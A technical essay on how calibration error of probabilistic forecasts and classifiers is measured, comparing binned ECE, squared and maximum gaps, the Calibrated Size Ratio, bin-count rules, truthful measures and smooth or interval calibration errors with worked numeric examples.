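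Errors can also offset each other in a diagram designed for extreme values. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) examines forecasts of values above a high threshold. One component of its calibration check compares how often values exceed the threshold with how often the forecast predicted they would, and the other checks the sizes of the excesses. A common plot multiplies the two components together. For one forecast with too heavy a tail, the combined curve crossed the diagonal and looked reasonably calibrated, although both components were clearly wrong.

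When events are rare, a small group of cases can have a much larger error than the rest. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) tested language models on diagnosing rare diseases. A model with 32 billion parameters had an ECE of 0.42 for the less rare diseases and 0.73 for the ultra-rare ones. A pooled ECE would still have shown serious miscalibration, since 0.42 is already very bad, but it would have understated the problem for patients with the rarest diseases. In a simpler experiment, *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) varied the share of positive cases and found that miscalibration grew as they became rarer.

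Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that predict 25 clinical conditions in intensive-care patients from health records and chest X-rays. MedFuse, the best-known of the models that combine both sources, had an overall ECE of about 2%, but they report severe calibration errors for individual conditions, especially uncommon ones. They found the same pattern with equal-count bins.

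But their measure exaggerates the problem because it groups patients by whether they had the condition. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 patients a 10% risk, and ten of them have the condition. Among those ten, the predicted risk is 10% and the observed frequency is 100%, so the measure shows a 90-point error even though the model is perfectly calibrated. A fair check would compare predicted and observed frequencies across all the patients scored for one condition, including those without it. Even then, grouping by condition or disease is a feature partition, which can separate errors among cases with equal scores. No score partition can do this.

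### Squared errors and the maximum gap

One response to dilution is to give large errors more weight. The table shows what this does in the 10,000-case example.

| Measure | Ten equal-count bins | Ten equal-width bins |
|---|---|---|
| Binned ECE | 0 | 0.0072 |
| Root of the squared version | 0 | 0.038 |
| Maximum gap | 0 | 0.36 |

Squaring the gaps helps with equal-width bins, where the 100 overconfident cases account for half of the ECE but 90% of the squared total. Still, a root of 0.038 could also come from a model that is off by 0.038 at every score, so a reader can't tell from the root that one region is off by 0.36. Squaring doesn't help with equal-count bins, because the errors cancel before the gaps are squared. It also works poorly when calibrated cases in the same bin dilute the error. If the 900 cases at 0.65 were calibrated, the exact root would be 0.036, but ten equal-count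 bins would give only 0.011.

Lane lists another bin-based measure, the imbalanced calibration error, which is meant to keep many small probabilities from dominating the average. Like any measure based on gaps within bins, it cannot detect errors that cancel out within a bin, however it weights the bins.

The maximum gap is not averaged across bins, and with equal-width bins it gives the true error of 0.36. However, it often comes from a bin with very few cases. *h-calibration* leaves the measure out of its evaluation because it relies on a single bin, ignores most of the predictions and is very sensitive to noise and to the choice of bins. *Socrates Loss* (2026) omits it for similar reasons but acknowledges that the worst error may matter more than the average when stakes are high.

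The largest gap in a set of bins can easily be due to chance, as an example in *Winning by Peeking* (2026) shows. The data are 178 resolved questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, sorted by price into ten bins. The largest deviation was in a bin of 33 questions, where prices implied a probability of 25% but only 12% of the events happened. That gap of 13 percentage points is only 1.7 standard errors. If a market were perfectly calibrated, at least one of ten independent bins would be off by at least 1.7 standard errors, in either direction, about 60% of the time. The paper concludes that the data fit a well-known bias in betting markets but are too few to establish it.

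An analyst who reports a maximum gap should therefore report the number of cases behind it and its standard error, and allow for having picked the largest gap from all the bins. The gap of 0.36 in the 10,000-case example is 16 standard errors, far more than a search over ten bins could produce by chance. If users act only on scores above a known threshold, testing those cases separately is simpler because it requires no search.

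### The Calibrated Size Ratio

Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, argue that an error should count for more when the model is nearly certain. A gap of 0.05 makes little difference at a confidence of 0.55. At 0.95, it means that the model is wrong twice as often as it implies. Their Calibrated Size Ratio, or CSR, uses no bins. For N answers,

CSR = (1/N) Σ 1/(1 − confidence), summed over the wrong answers.

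A wrong answer adds 2.5 to the sum at a confidence of 0.60, 20 at 0.95, and 1,000 at 0.999. For a calibrated model, the expected ratio is 1, because the share of wrong answers at confidence c is 1 − c and each adds 1/(1 − c). A ratio above 1 indicates overconfidence. Martin-Maroto and colleagues take a ratio of 10 to mean that one would expect these wrong answers from a calibrated dataset ten times as large.

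They also derive the standard deviation of the ratio for a calibrated model, which is approximately

σ = (1/N) √(Σ confidence/(1 − confidence)), summed over all answers.

CSR is then z = (CSR − 1)/σ standard deviations above 1. They use the normal distribution to convert z into a "risk probability", but the name is misleading because the value is one minus the p-value of a test for overconfidence. If the normal approximation were exact, a calibrated model would therefore exceed 84% about one time in six.

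In the 10,000-case example, with the scores taken as confidences and the events as correct answers, the calibrated cases contribute 0.9 to the ratio. The cases at 0.65 contribute 0.09 × 0.31/0.35 = 0.080, and those at 0.95 contribute 0.01 × 0.41/0.05 = 0.082. The total is about 1.06, which is 6.4 standard deviations above 1 because σ is only about 0.0096. The CSR therefore detects an error that ten equal-count bins miss completely, and the miscalibrated region doesn't have to be specified in advance. It is less sensitive than the direct test of the 100 cases at 0.95, because the ratio includes the noise from all the other answers.

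Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that the ECE and the CSR can disagree by any amount. They arrange the confidences so that the answers are calibrated within each bin, except for one wrong answer with a confidence of 1 − δ. That answer adds less than 1/N to the ECE but 1/(Nδ) to the CSR, which grows without bound as δ shrinks. With 10,000 answers and δ = 10⁻⁸, the ECE is below 0.0001 and the CSR is at least 10,000. The proof also shows that one answer can determine the CSR.

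This also happens in their experiments, which used XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, on fifteen datasets. Without recalibration, the ratio was more than three standard deviations above 1 on two datasets. It was that high on ten datasets after isotonic regression and on none after Platt scaling. On the accelerometer data, isotonic regression more than halved the ECE, from 0.0089 to 0.0041, while the CSR rose from 3.4 to about 31,000. Isotonic regression can assign a confidence of exactly 1 if every answer in its top step was right in the fitting data. A later wrong answer at that confidence would make the ratio infinite, so Martin-Maroto and colleagues capped confidences at 1 − 10⁻⁸.

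The enormous ratios largely reflect this cap. On the diabetes data, with 154 test cases, the CSR after isotonic regression was about 649,352. Almost all of that could come from one wrong answer at the cap, which contributes 10⁸/154, or about 649,351. With a cap of 1 − 10⁻⁶, the ratio would have been about 6,500. Being certain and wrong is a real fault in a model, but the size of the ratio is a very poor measure of how often that happens.

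The ratio is also very noisy when many confidences are close to 1. On data about phishing websites, the CSR without recalibration was 1.52, which would suggest considerable overconfidence, but its standard deviation was 10.2. The normal approximation is imperfect in small samples. In simulations of calibrated models with 100 answers, 0.7% of the ratios were more than three standard deviations above 1, compared with the expected 0.13%.

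Overconfidence and underconfidence can still offset each other in the CSR, across the whole range of scores. If the 900 cases at 0.65 were right 93% of the time, the ratio in the 10,000-case example would be exactly 1. In the equal-count bin, an accuracy of 69% was enough to cancel the overconfidence, but the CSR requires more underconfidence because it gives more weight to errors near certainty. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids this by measuring overconfidence and underconfidence separately, as two parts that add up to the exact ECE. In the 10,000-case example, with the original 69% accuracy, each part is 0.0036, so the split reveals both errors but still averages them over all 10,000 cases.

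## How the number of bins changes the score and the ranking of models

An analyst has to choose the number of bins, whatever power of the gap they use. In the 10,000-case example, increasing the number of equal-count bins from ten to 100 revealed an error that ten bins had hidden. In a real sample, the same increase also leaves each bin with a tenth as many cases, which makes its observed frequency about three times as noisy.

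Futami and Fujisawa split the total error of a binned ECE into a binning bias and a statistical bias. The binning bias is the calibration error that cancels inside bins, and it lowers the result. The statistical bias comes from the finite sample, and on average it raises the result above the exact ECE of the coarser predictor with one score per bin. Because the two biases work in opposite directions, a measured ECE is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the exact one, and it can look plausible when two large errors offset each other.

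### The sampling floor

The squared version of the error shows most clearly how noise accumulates. Take a bin with n_b cases. Let μ_b be the average residual there and σ_b² the variance of outcome minus score. The squared gap in the bin then has the expected value

E[(o_b − e_b)²] = μ_b² + σ_b²/n_b.

The binned error weights each bin's variance term, σ_b²/n_b, by n_b/n, which cancels the n_b. Every occupied bin therefore adds σ_b²/n to the total, however many cases it holds.

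In a calibrated model μ_b is zero and σ_b² is the average of z(1 − z) over the scores in the bin. If the scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, z(1 − z) averages 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, so B bins add up to a sampling floor of about

B/(6n).

Chatterjee and Barber (2026) derive this floor for equal-width bins in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, with a small correction for empty bins. Equal-count bins need no correction. With ten bins and 1,000 cases, the floor is 0.0017 and its square root is 0.041. The table gives the square root for other sizes.

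| Cases | 10 bins | 20 bins | 100 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.129 | 0.183 | 0.408 |
| 1,000 | 0.041 | 0.058 | 0.129 |
| 10,000 | 0.013 | 0.018 | 0.041 |

A perfectly calibrated model tested on 1,000 cases appears to be off by four percentage points. For the same scores, the ordinary ECE with absolute gaps would be about 0.31 × √(B/n) for such a model, where B is the number of bins and n is the number of cases. With ten bins and 1,000 cases, that is 0.031.

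The floor also depends on the model. If all the scores are close to 0.5, z(1 − z) is about 0.25, and 1,000 cases split into ten equal bins give a root of about 0.050. If the scores are all close to 0.99, the root is about 0.010. Both models could be perfectly calibrated, yet one would look five times worse in a table of results. Kumar and colleagues also warn that the plain estimate is too high, by an amount that may differ between models.

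### Subtracting the noise

Since the excess in each bin is σ_b²/n_b, one can estimate it from the data and subtract it. A convenient way to do this for squared errors is to replace the squared gap in a bin with the average of

(y_i − z_i)(y_j − z_j)

over all pairs of different cases i and j in the bin. In a calibrated model each factor averages zero and the outcomes are independent, so the product averages zero as well. *T-Cal* (2022) builds a statistical test of calibration on a debiased estimate of the squared error, because the plain estimate is not zero on average even when the model is calibrated. The correction requires at least two cases in a bin, as *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) points out, since a single case says nothing about the variance.

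In a small sample, the debiased estimate can be negative, even though a squared error can't be. This happens with the ten rain forecasts from the first section. In five bins of two, the plain squared error is 0.055, which has a root of 0.23. The products of the two errors in each bin are 0.005, −0.2, −0.2, −0.175 and −0.085, and their mean, the debiased estimate, is −0.131. It is negative because in four of the five bins one forecast was too high and the other too low, which is more disagreement than chance would usually produce. Analysts who need a root often set negative estimates to zero, but that brings back some of the upward bias.

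Debiasing removes the average upward bias in the calibration error but not its random variation. For a calibrated model with evenly spread scores, ten bins and 1,000 cases, the debiased squared error has a standard deviation of about 0.0008. A debiased root-mean-square error of 0.028, which is about 0.0008 when squared, is therefore only one standard deviation from perfect calibration. There is less theory for absolute errors, where Kumar and colleagues subtract an approximation of the bias and describe their estimator as a heuristic.

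Nor does debiasing recover an error that has cancelled, because it estimates the population error for the chosen bins.

### How many bins to use

To find the best number of bins, one needs an assumption about how fast the true frequency can change. Futami and Fujisawa assume that between two scores it changes by at most L times the distance between them. (A calibrated model has L = 1, because its true frequency equals the score.) For equal-width bins, they prove that the average distance between binned and exact ECE is at most

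(1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2 / n).

The first term bounds the binning bias and shrinks as the number of bins, B, increases, while the second bounds the noise and grows. Their sum is smallest when B is proportional to n^(1/3), and it then falls in proportion to 1/n^(1/3). Equal-count bins give the same rates with larger constants.

This rule sets how fast the number of bins should grow with the number of cases, but not the number itself. For 1,000 cases the cube root is 10, but with L = 1 the formula is smallest at about 23 bins. Its value there is 0.27, which guarantees almost nothing. With a million cases the best number is about 226 and the limit falls to 0.027, so a thousand times as much data makes the limit ten times smaller. Futami and Fujisawa also show that binning can't improve on this rate even when the frequency curve is smoother, although other ways of estimating a curve can.

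In the 10,000-case example, the cube-root rule gives 22 equal-count bins. The population ECE would then be about 0.004, and chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.017. The rule is a reasonable compromise for the average over all scores, but the ECE would still not reveal the 100 overconfident cases.

Chatterjee and Barber tested four rules for the number of bins in simulations with known errors: 10, n^(1/3), √n and n/20. Ten bins missed much of the error when the true frequency oscillated quickly with the score. With n/20 bins, the estimate stayed too high however large the sample was. This matches the floor formula, which gives 1/120 (square root 0.09) for 20 cases per bin at any n. With n^(1/3) and √n bins, the estimates eventually came close to the true error, but this took much larger samples for the more irregular curves.

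They then applied the same rules to four pretrained language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They used a debiased estimate from 50,000 reviews as the reference value. Ten bins worked well for two of the models. For the other two, ten bins worked inconsistently, n^(1/3) bins still gave a noticeable bias, and the estimate from √n bins approached the reference value gradually. No rule was best for all four models, and an analyst with only the test data would not have known which to pick.

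Papers choose the number of bins in different ways. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* uses Sturges' rule, which gives only 21 bins for a million cases. It reports that, with at least 500 answers, a square-root rule or a fixed number of bins leads to the same qualitative conclusions. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the monotonic sweep to set the number.

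The best number also depends on the purpose. Detecting that a model is miscalibrated is easier than estimating by how much, so a test can afford far more bins. Kipnis gives a formula for forecasts of continuous quantities. If ε is the smallest binned error worth detecting and R is the acceptable sum of the false-alarm and miss rates, the largest usable number of bins is

n²ε⁴ / (8q²),

where q is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability R/2. For 5,000 cases, ε = 0.127 and R = 0.1, this gives 303 bins, against a cube root of 17. The formula is very sensitive to ε, which the analyst has to choose beforehand. Halving it cuts the number of bins by a factor of 16.

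### No estimator works for every population

Better bins or corrections can't remove the need for an assumption. Adapting a theorem by Angelopoulos and colleagues, Chatterjee and Barber show that no estimator of the exact squared ECE is uniformly consistent, meaning that no sample size guarantees a small error for every population. If the model can produce all the scores in some interval around a value c, then for any estimator and any sample size n, there are populations where the estimator's average is wrong by c(1 − c)/2 or an amount arbitrarily close to it. At c = 0.5, this is 0.125.

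The proof compares two populations that can't be distinguished by sampling. The first is calibrated, and its scores are all different and very close to 0.5. The second consists of a billion cases drawn from the first, with their outcomes recorded. Each score in the second population belongs to one case with one fixed outcome, so the true frequency at every score is 0 or 1, and the exact squared ECE is about 0.25.

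If we draw 1,000 cases at random with replacement from the second population, the chance of drawing any case twice is less than 0.0005. A sample without repeats looks just like one from the calibrated population, so any estimator must give nearly the same average result for both populations. The true values are 0 and 0.25, so that average must be off by about 0.125 or more for at least one of them.

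The construction by Kumar and colleagues in the previous section shows that any choice of bins can miss calibration error. This argument shows the same for every estimator, including those without bins. It relies on a residual that jumps wildly between neighbouring scores, which few people would expect of a real model. But the sample can't confirm that expectation, so it has to come from knowledge of the model.

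### A jump from zero to one half

A model can be very close to a calibrated one and still have an exact ECE of almost one half. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two equally common kinds of case, one in which the event never happens and one in which it always does. A model that scores every case 0.5 is calibrated, with an exact ECE of 0. If it instead scores the first kind 0.499 and the second 0.501, its exact ECE rises to 0.499.

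With equal-width bins, the binned ECE depends on whether the number of bins is odd or even. An odd number puts both scores in the middle bin, where the mean score and the observed frequency are both 0.5, so the binned ECE is 0. An even number puts a cut at exactly 0.5, which separates the two scores and gives a binned ECE of 0.499. In *How Flawed Is ECE?*, Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues (2024) plotted the result for 1,000 cases of this type, with scores even closer to 0.5. As the number of bins went from 1 to 100, the ECE alternated between about 0 and about 0.5.

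The ECE varies less erratically with equal-count bins here. An even number of bins separates the two kinds, while an odd number mixes them only in the middle bin, so the ECE is about 0.33 with three bins and 0.40 with five.

Realistic models can have such jumps too. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that the exact ECE is continuous at a given model only if it equals the average distance between the model's scores and the true probabilities of the individual cases. A calibrated model has an exact ECE of zero, so it meets this condition only if it gives every case its true probability. The ECE can jump at any other calibrated model, such as the forecaster who announces 30% every morning. In a finite population, a jump also requires two inputs with exactly the same score, and a small random change to the scores would almost certainly break the tie.

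Ties are still a problem, though, when language models state their confidence. In *Rescaling confidence*, most of GPT-5.2's stated confidences on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, were values such as 90, 95 and 100. Its ECE differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins, because a small shift in a boundary moved a large block of answers from one bin to another.

### Rankings that reverse

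The number of bins can change the ranking of models as well as their scores, because the noise differs between models. Suppose we test two models on 10,000 cases. Model A gives half the cases scores near 0.1 and half near 0.9, but the true frequencies are 0.13 and 0.87. Model B gives half the cases scores near 0.4 and half near 0.6, and it is perfectly calibrated. The table shows the square root of the expected squared error with equal-count bins.

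| Model | 20 bins | 2,000 bins |
|---|---|---|
| A, off by 0.03 | 0.034 | 0.153 |
| B, calibrated | 0.022 | 0.219 |

With 20 bins, B correctly ranks as better calibrated. With 2,000 bins of five cases each, the noise is much larger than the residual of 0.03, and A scores better because its outcomes are easier to predict. With one case per bin, the squared error is the Brier score.

In *Making and Evaluating Calibrated Forecasts*, Lu, Hartline and colleagues (2025) found a reversal of this kind in real networks, replicating a result that Minderer and colleagues published in 2021. They fine-tuned six image classifiers on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, saved versions throughout training, and recalibrated each version with temperature scaling. They then measured the equal-count ECE of the top answer on 10,000 test images. Versions with lower log loss (another overall measure of predictive quality)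 had higher calibration errors when measured with 20 bins, but lower errors with 2,000 bins.

Lu and colleagues take the reversal as evidence that binned ECE is unreliable for ranking models. That seems fair, but the ranking from 2,000 bins deserves less trust than the other. With five images per bin, much of the measured error is the floor, and a better predictor usually has a lower floor. That ranking is therefore probably closer to a ranking by accuracy than by calibration.

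The ranking of models often stays the same across commonly used bin counts. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compares the published confidences of a decision model with two recalibrated versions. As the number of equal-width bins increased from 5 to 20, the average ECE rose from 0.133 to 0.156 for the published confidences, from 0.065 to 0.090 with temperature scaling, and from 0.096 to 0.116 with isotonic regression. The ranking never changed. It was also the same with ten equal-count bins, although the gap between the two recalibrated versions was only 0.014 there.

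*Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) also reports stable rankings of recalibration methods, with 20 to 50 bins for the ECE and 15 to 40 for the unweighted average over bins. The value of the unweighted average changed more, because it gives bins with few samples the same weight as full ones. Segmentation models classify every pixel of an image, so their samples are very large and the floor is low. These two results are compatible with the reversals because a ranking is stable when the differences between models are large compared with the noise, and 2,000 bins on 10,000 images is far outside normal practice.

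### When an honest forecast gets a worse score

A measure is truthful if a forecaster who reports the true probabilities gets the lowest expected error. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that the ECE and its usual binned versions are not truthful.

Suppose the true probabilities of 1,000 events are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A forecaster who knows and reports them all fills ten equal-width bins, and the square root of the expected squared calibration error is 0.041. If another forecaster says 0.5 every time, all the forecasts fall in one bin and the figure drops to 0.013. A forecaster who always says 0.51 is slightly miscalibrated but still gets 0.016, which is lower than the first forecaster's error. Hartline and colleagues prove more generally that, with any of the calibration measures known before theirs, replacing all the forecasts with their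 average never raises the error, whatever the outcomes.

The constant forecaster gains by changing the bins. Hartline and colleagues remove this advantage with an identity about variances. Let p_i be the true probability for case i and y_i its outcome. If the forecaster reports the truth and the outcomes are independent, the expected squared total of the errors in a bin is

E[(Σ (p_i − y_i))²] = Σ p_i(1 − p_i), summed over the cases in the bin.

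This holds because the variance of a sum of independent outcomes is the sum of their variances. Adding up the bins therefore gives the sum of p_i(1 − p_i) over all the cases, however the forecaster's reports divide them. The squared binned ECE divides each squared total by the size of its bin, so the result depends on the binning, and a truthful forecaster with many small bins gets a larger expected penalty than one with a few large bins.

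The remedy is to leave out that division, which amounts to a change of weights:

ordinary squared error = Σ (n_b/n) · (o_b − e_b)²

truthful squared error = Σ (n_b/n)² · (o_b − e_b)².

For any set of reports, the expected value of the truthful version is the sum of two terms. The first is the value the measure would have if the true probabilities replaced the outcomes, which is zero for a truthful forecaster. The second is Σ p_i(1 − p_i)/n², which the forecaster can't influence. So no reports can have a lower expected error than the true probabilities. In the example, the constant forecaster in a single bin now only ties with the truthful one.

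With equal-count bins, every n_b/n is 1/B, so the truthful version is the ordinary squared error divided by B. The ordinary squared error is therefore already truthful for any number of equal-count bins, provided the analyst breaks ties at random. In the same example with ten bins of 100 cases, the constant forecaster's root rises from 0.013 to about 0.049, above the truthful forecaster's 0.041. If tied cases shared one oversized bin, as Gopalan and colleagues allow, the constant forecast would regain its advantage under the ordinary weights.

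For models with several classes, Lu and colleagues show that averaging a truthful measure over the classes keeps it truthful, but applying it to the top answer does not, because the model's prediction then determines which event is scored. Suppose there are 100 classes and the best possible predictor is right 90% of the time. Its expected truthful squared error for the top answer is 0.09/n. A predictor that ignores the input and gives every class a probability of 1% has an expected error of 0.0099/n, about a ninth as large.

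### What truthfulness leaves unsolved

Lu and colleagues prove that if two models are calibrated and one has an equal or lower expected loss in every decision problem, their class-by-class measure preserves that order for any number of bins. For a calibrated model, the expected value of the measure is the expected Brier loss times a constant, so the measure ranks two perfectly calibrated models by how informative they are, whereas a pure measure of calibration would give them the same score.

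For miscalibrated models, the order can still depend on the bins. With 20 bins, dividing the squared errors by the number of bins gives 0.000056 for model A and 0.000024 for model B. With 2,000 bins, model A falls to 0.000012 while model B stays at 0.000024, so the ranking reverses as before. Lu and colleagues give calculated examples in which the desired order holds when miscalibration is mild, about the size of the sampling error. That is reassuring for well-calibrated models, but a residual of 0.03 is three times the typical sampling error of 0.01 for 10,000 cases.

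In their experiments, the truthful measure ranked the saved networks consistently, falling with the log loss at both 20 and 2,000 bins. When they pooled all six designs, they checked the order within the longest chain of networks in which each beat the next on every loss they tested. The measure is closely related to the Brier loss, so good agreement within a chain selected by losses is not very surprising.

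The value is also harder to interpret. With 20 equal-count bins, a model that is off by 0.10 at every score has an expected truthful squared error of slightly more than 0.01/20 = 0.0005, which does not resemble the 0.10 gap between probability and frequency.

Errors can still cancel within a bin. In the 10,000-case example, ten equal-count bins give a population error of zero under either set of weights. Hartline and colleagues note that with a single bin their type of measure can be zero for a miscalibrated model. They therefore let the number of equal-count bins grow as n^(1/3), so that a fixed error eventually shows up as n increases. They also propose an averaged two-bin error, which doesn't require choosing a number of bins.

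### Binned and smoothed errors on image models

Chidambaram and colleagues asked whether these problems affect the models that people evaluate in practice. They compared the binned ECE with a continuous alternative, the logit-smoothed ECE. To compute it, they added random noise to each logit (the raw number that a model converts into a probability), converted the result into a score, and took the exact ECE of the noisy scores. The noise makes nearby scores overlap, so a tiny change to the model can no longer separate cases that had the same score. They estimated the true frequency at each noisy score by averaging the outcomes of all the cases, with more weight on those with similar logits.

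The smoothed ECE replaces the bin width with a noise level, whose standard deviation is set to 1 divided by the number of bins. In the two-point example, the smoothed ECE stayed near zero except at the largest noise levels, while the binned ECE kept jumping.

On real image classifiers, the binned ECE and its smoothed version had almost the same values. For three pretrained networks on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the binned ECE hardly changed between 1 and 100 bins, and the choice of measure did not change which network was best calibrated. Results were similar for a wider range of pretrained networks on ImageNet. Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that the theoretical faults of the ECE may not matter much in practice, though they say their evaluation is not comprehensive.

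This is good evidence against worrying routinely about the number of bins. The single-bin result suggests that the values were so stable because the residuals of these networks probably had the same sign at nearly every score, so little could cancel within a bin. Noise also has little effect on the calibration error in that case, because it inflates an absolute gap only when it is large enough to reverse the gap's sign. The networks that Lu and colleagues ranked had been temperature-scaled, and the number of bins probably matters most for such recalibrated models.

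Agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence that neither misses a calibration error, because both average over cases with similar scores. Errors within a range of scores narrower than the bin or the noise can cancel out in both measures.

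## Measures that combine many partitions of the score

Judging whether a measure misses calibration error requires a definition of the error that doesn't depend on bins. The exact ECE is one such definition, but it can jump from 0 to almost one half when the scores change by a thousandth, and no estimator of it works for every population. Błasiok and colleagues propose measuring how far the scores would have to move to become calibrated. Several recent measures approximate this distance by combining many partitions of the scores.

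### The distance to the nearest calibrated model

The distance from calibration of a model f is

d(f) = min E|f(X) − g(X)|, over all calibrated models g.

In the earlier example with scores of 0.499 and 0.501, the exact ECE is 0.499, but changing every score to 0.50 makes the model calibrated. The model's distance from calibration is therefore at most 0.001.

The distance is never larger than the exact ECE, because replacing each score with its true frequency always gives a calibrated model and moves the scores by the exact ECE on average. Another correction may move them less. In the 10,000-case example, correcting the 900 cases at 0.65 and the 100 at 0.95 separately gives an average move of 0.0072. Giving all 1,000 cases a score of 0.68 also produces a calibrated model, with an average move of only (900 × 0.03 + 100 × 0.27)/10,000 = 0.0054.

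Błasiok and colleagues call a measure consistent if, for some positive constants a, b, c and s that hold for every model and population,

b · d^s ≤ measure ≤ a · d^c.

The lower limit rules out measures that can be near zero for a model far from calibration, and the upper limit rules out measures that can be well above zero for a model very close to calibration. The exact ECE breaks the upper limit, as the example with 0.499 and 0.501 shows. An ordinary binned ECE breaks the lower limit because errors can cancel inside its bins. The Brier score also breaks the upper limit because it is above zero for calibrated but uninformative forecasts.

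### Why scores and outcomes are not enough

The distance depends on the inputs as well as on the scores and outcomes. Suppose that, in the 10,000-case example, the inputs make it possible to pick out 36 non-events among the cases at 0.95 and 36 events among the cases at 0.65. Swapping the scores of these two sets leaves 95 events in the 100 cases at 0.95 and 585 in the 900 at 0.65, so the model is calibrated. The swap changes 72 scores by 0.30 each, an average absolute change of 0.0022 over all 10,000 cases. Someone with only a list of scores and outcomes can't tell whether such a swap is possible.

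Błasiok and colleagues use a similar swap to prove a general limit. Suppose a model gives 5,000 cases a score of 0.51 and 5,000 a score of 0.49, and the event happens in 49% of the first group and 51% of the second. This could come about in two ways:

- In the first population, the group at 0.51 consists of 100 cases where the event never happens and 4,900 coin tosses. The group at 0.49 consists of 100 cases where it always happens and 4,900 coin tosses. Swapping the scores of the 200 predictable cases calibrates the model, so the distance is at most 200 × 0.02/10,000 = 0.0004.
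- In the second population, nothing in the inputs separates cases with the same score. The best correction is to score everything 0.50, and the distance is 0.01.

The scores and outcomes have the same distribution in both populations, so any measure based on them alone must give both the same value, although one distance is 25 times the other. If the scores are 0.5 ± α, the two distances are about 4α² and α, and the ratio of the second to the first grows without limit as α shrinks, so no such measure can stay within a fixed factor of the distance d. The best possible guarantee is a quadratic approximation, for example a value that always lies between d and a constant times √d. This guarantee is loose for small errors. If a measure lies between d and 4√d, a value of 0.04 is compatible with any distance from 0.0001 to 0.04.

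### Smooth calibration error

The smooth calibration error reaches this quadratic limit. It is the largest value of

E[w(Z) · (Y − Z)]

over all weight functions w that stay between −1 and 1 and never change faster than the score does. Without the limit on slope, one could set w to 1 wherever the residual is positive and to −1 wherever it is negative, and the result would be the exact ECE. With the limit, errors of opposite sign at almost the same score largely cancel. For the scores 0.499 and 0.501, the two weights can differ by at most 0.002, so the smooth calibration error is about 0.0005. In the 10,000-case example, the weights at 0.65 and 0.95 can differ by 0.30, and the result is 0.0036 × 0.30 = 0.0011.

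Błasiok and colleagues prove that this measure is always within a factor of two of the lower distance, the smallest distance compatible with the scores and outcomes. They also show that its sampling error is of order 1/√n in every population, whereas the best guarantee for a binned ECE is of order 1/n^(1/3).

The smooth calibration error also indicates how much an analyst could lower the Brier score by adding a correction to each score, as long as the correction changes no faster than the score. The largest possible reduction lies between the square of the smooth calibration error and twice its value, according to a result cited in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, use this link to study ordinary training with a penalty on large models. If the family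 of models is rich enough to contain its own smooth corrections, the smooth calibration error on the training data is at most √(λ + ε), where λ is the strength of the penalty and ε is how far training stopped from the optimum. A weaker penalty lowers this limit but allows a more complex model, whose error on new cases may be larger.

### Interval calibration error

Błasiok and colleagues also propose a measure that is closer to ordinary bins. For any partition of the scores into intervals, they add the binned ECE to the average bin width, weighting each width by the bin's share of cases. The interval calibration error is the smallest such sum:

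interval error = min (binned ECE + average width), over all partitions.

Without the width term, a single bin from 0 to 1 would give an error of zero to any model whose mean score equals the base rate. With the term, a wide bin lowers the sum only if it reduces the measured error by more than it increases the width term. In the 10,000-case example, the top equal-count bin runs from 0.60 to 0.95 and holds a tenth of the cases, so it adds 0.035 to the sum but removes only 0.0072 of measured error. Separate, very narrow bins for the two groups have almost no width, so the smallest sum in the population is 0.0072.

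Adding the average bin width to a binned ECE also gives an upper limit on the distance from calibration. Replacing each score with the observed frequency in its bin makes the model calibrated. Each old score is within one bin width of the bin's mean score, and the mean score differs from the observed frequency by the bin's gap, so the scores move on average by at most the average width plus the binned ECE. Conversely, the interval error is at most 4√d, where d is the lower distance.

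Searching through all partitions isn't practical, so Błasiok and colleagues restrict the search to equal-width bins of width 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. For each width, they shift the whole grid by a random offset, average the binned ECE over many offsets, and add the width. Their measure is the smallest of these sums. The random offsets remove the dependence on whether the number of bins is odd or even. With scores of 0.499 and 0.501 and bins of width 1/32, a cut falls between the two scores for 6.4% of offsets, so the average binned ECE is 0.032 and the sum is 0.063. No other width in the series gives a smaller sum. The measure is far steadier than a binned ECE that alternates between 0 and 0.499, but its value is still more than 60 times the distance from calibration, which is 0.001.

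The measure also needs a lot of data. For a calibrated model with the same scores as in the 10,000-case example, and a sample of the same size, the best width is about 1/64, which adds 0.016, and chance adds about 0.021. The model would get about 0.036 despite being calibrated, so an error of 0.0072 would be hard to detect.

Błasiok and colleagues advise people who want to keep their ordinary bins to shift all the boundaries together by a random amount and add the average bin width to the reported ECE. With ten equal-width bins, the 10,000-case example then gets 0.107 instead of 0.0072. Apart from sampling error, this is a valid upper limit on the distance, but 0.1 of it is the same for every model, so that part doesn't help compare models.

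The advice seems more useful for equal-count bins, whose widths depend on the scores. Here the sum is 0.085, and a reader would see from the top bin's large share of it that the binned ECE of zero covers a wide range. The proof also allows a tighter limit, which replaces the width with the average distance between a score and its bin's mean score. This lowers the sum to 0.018.

### The averaged two-bin error

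Hartline and colleagues avoid choosing a width at all. Their averaged two-bin error cuts the scores at a single threshold q, adds up the errors on each side, squares the two sums, and averages the result over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

ATB splits the predictions into two bins at a threshold q and sums the differences between the score z_i and the outcome y_i in each bin. It squares the two sums, adds them, divides by n², where n is the number of predictions, and averages the result over q: ATB = average over q of (1/n²) · [(Σ (z_i − y_i) for z_i < q)² + (Σ (z_i − y_i) for z_i ≥ q)²].

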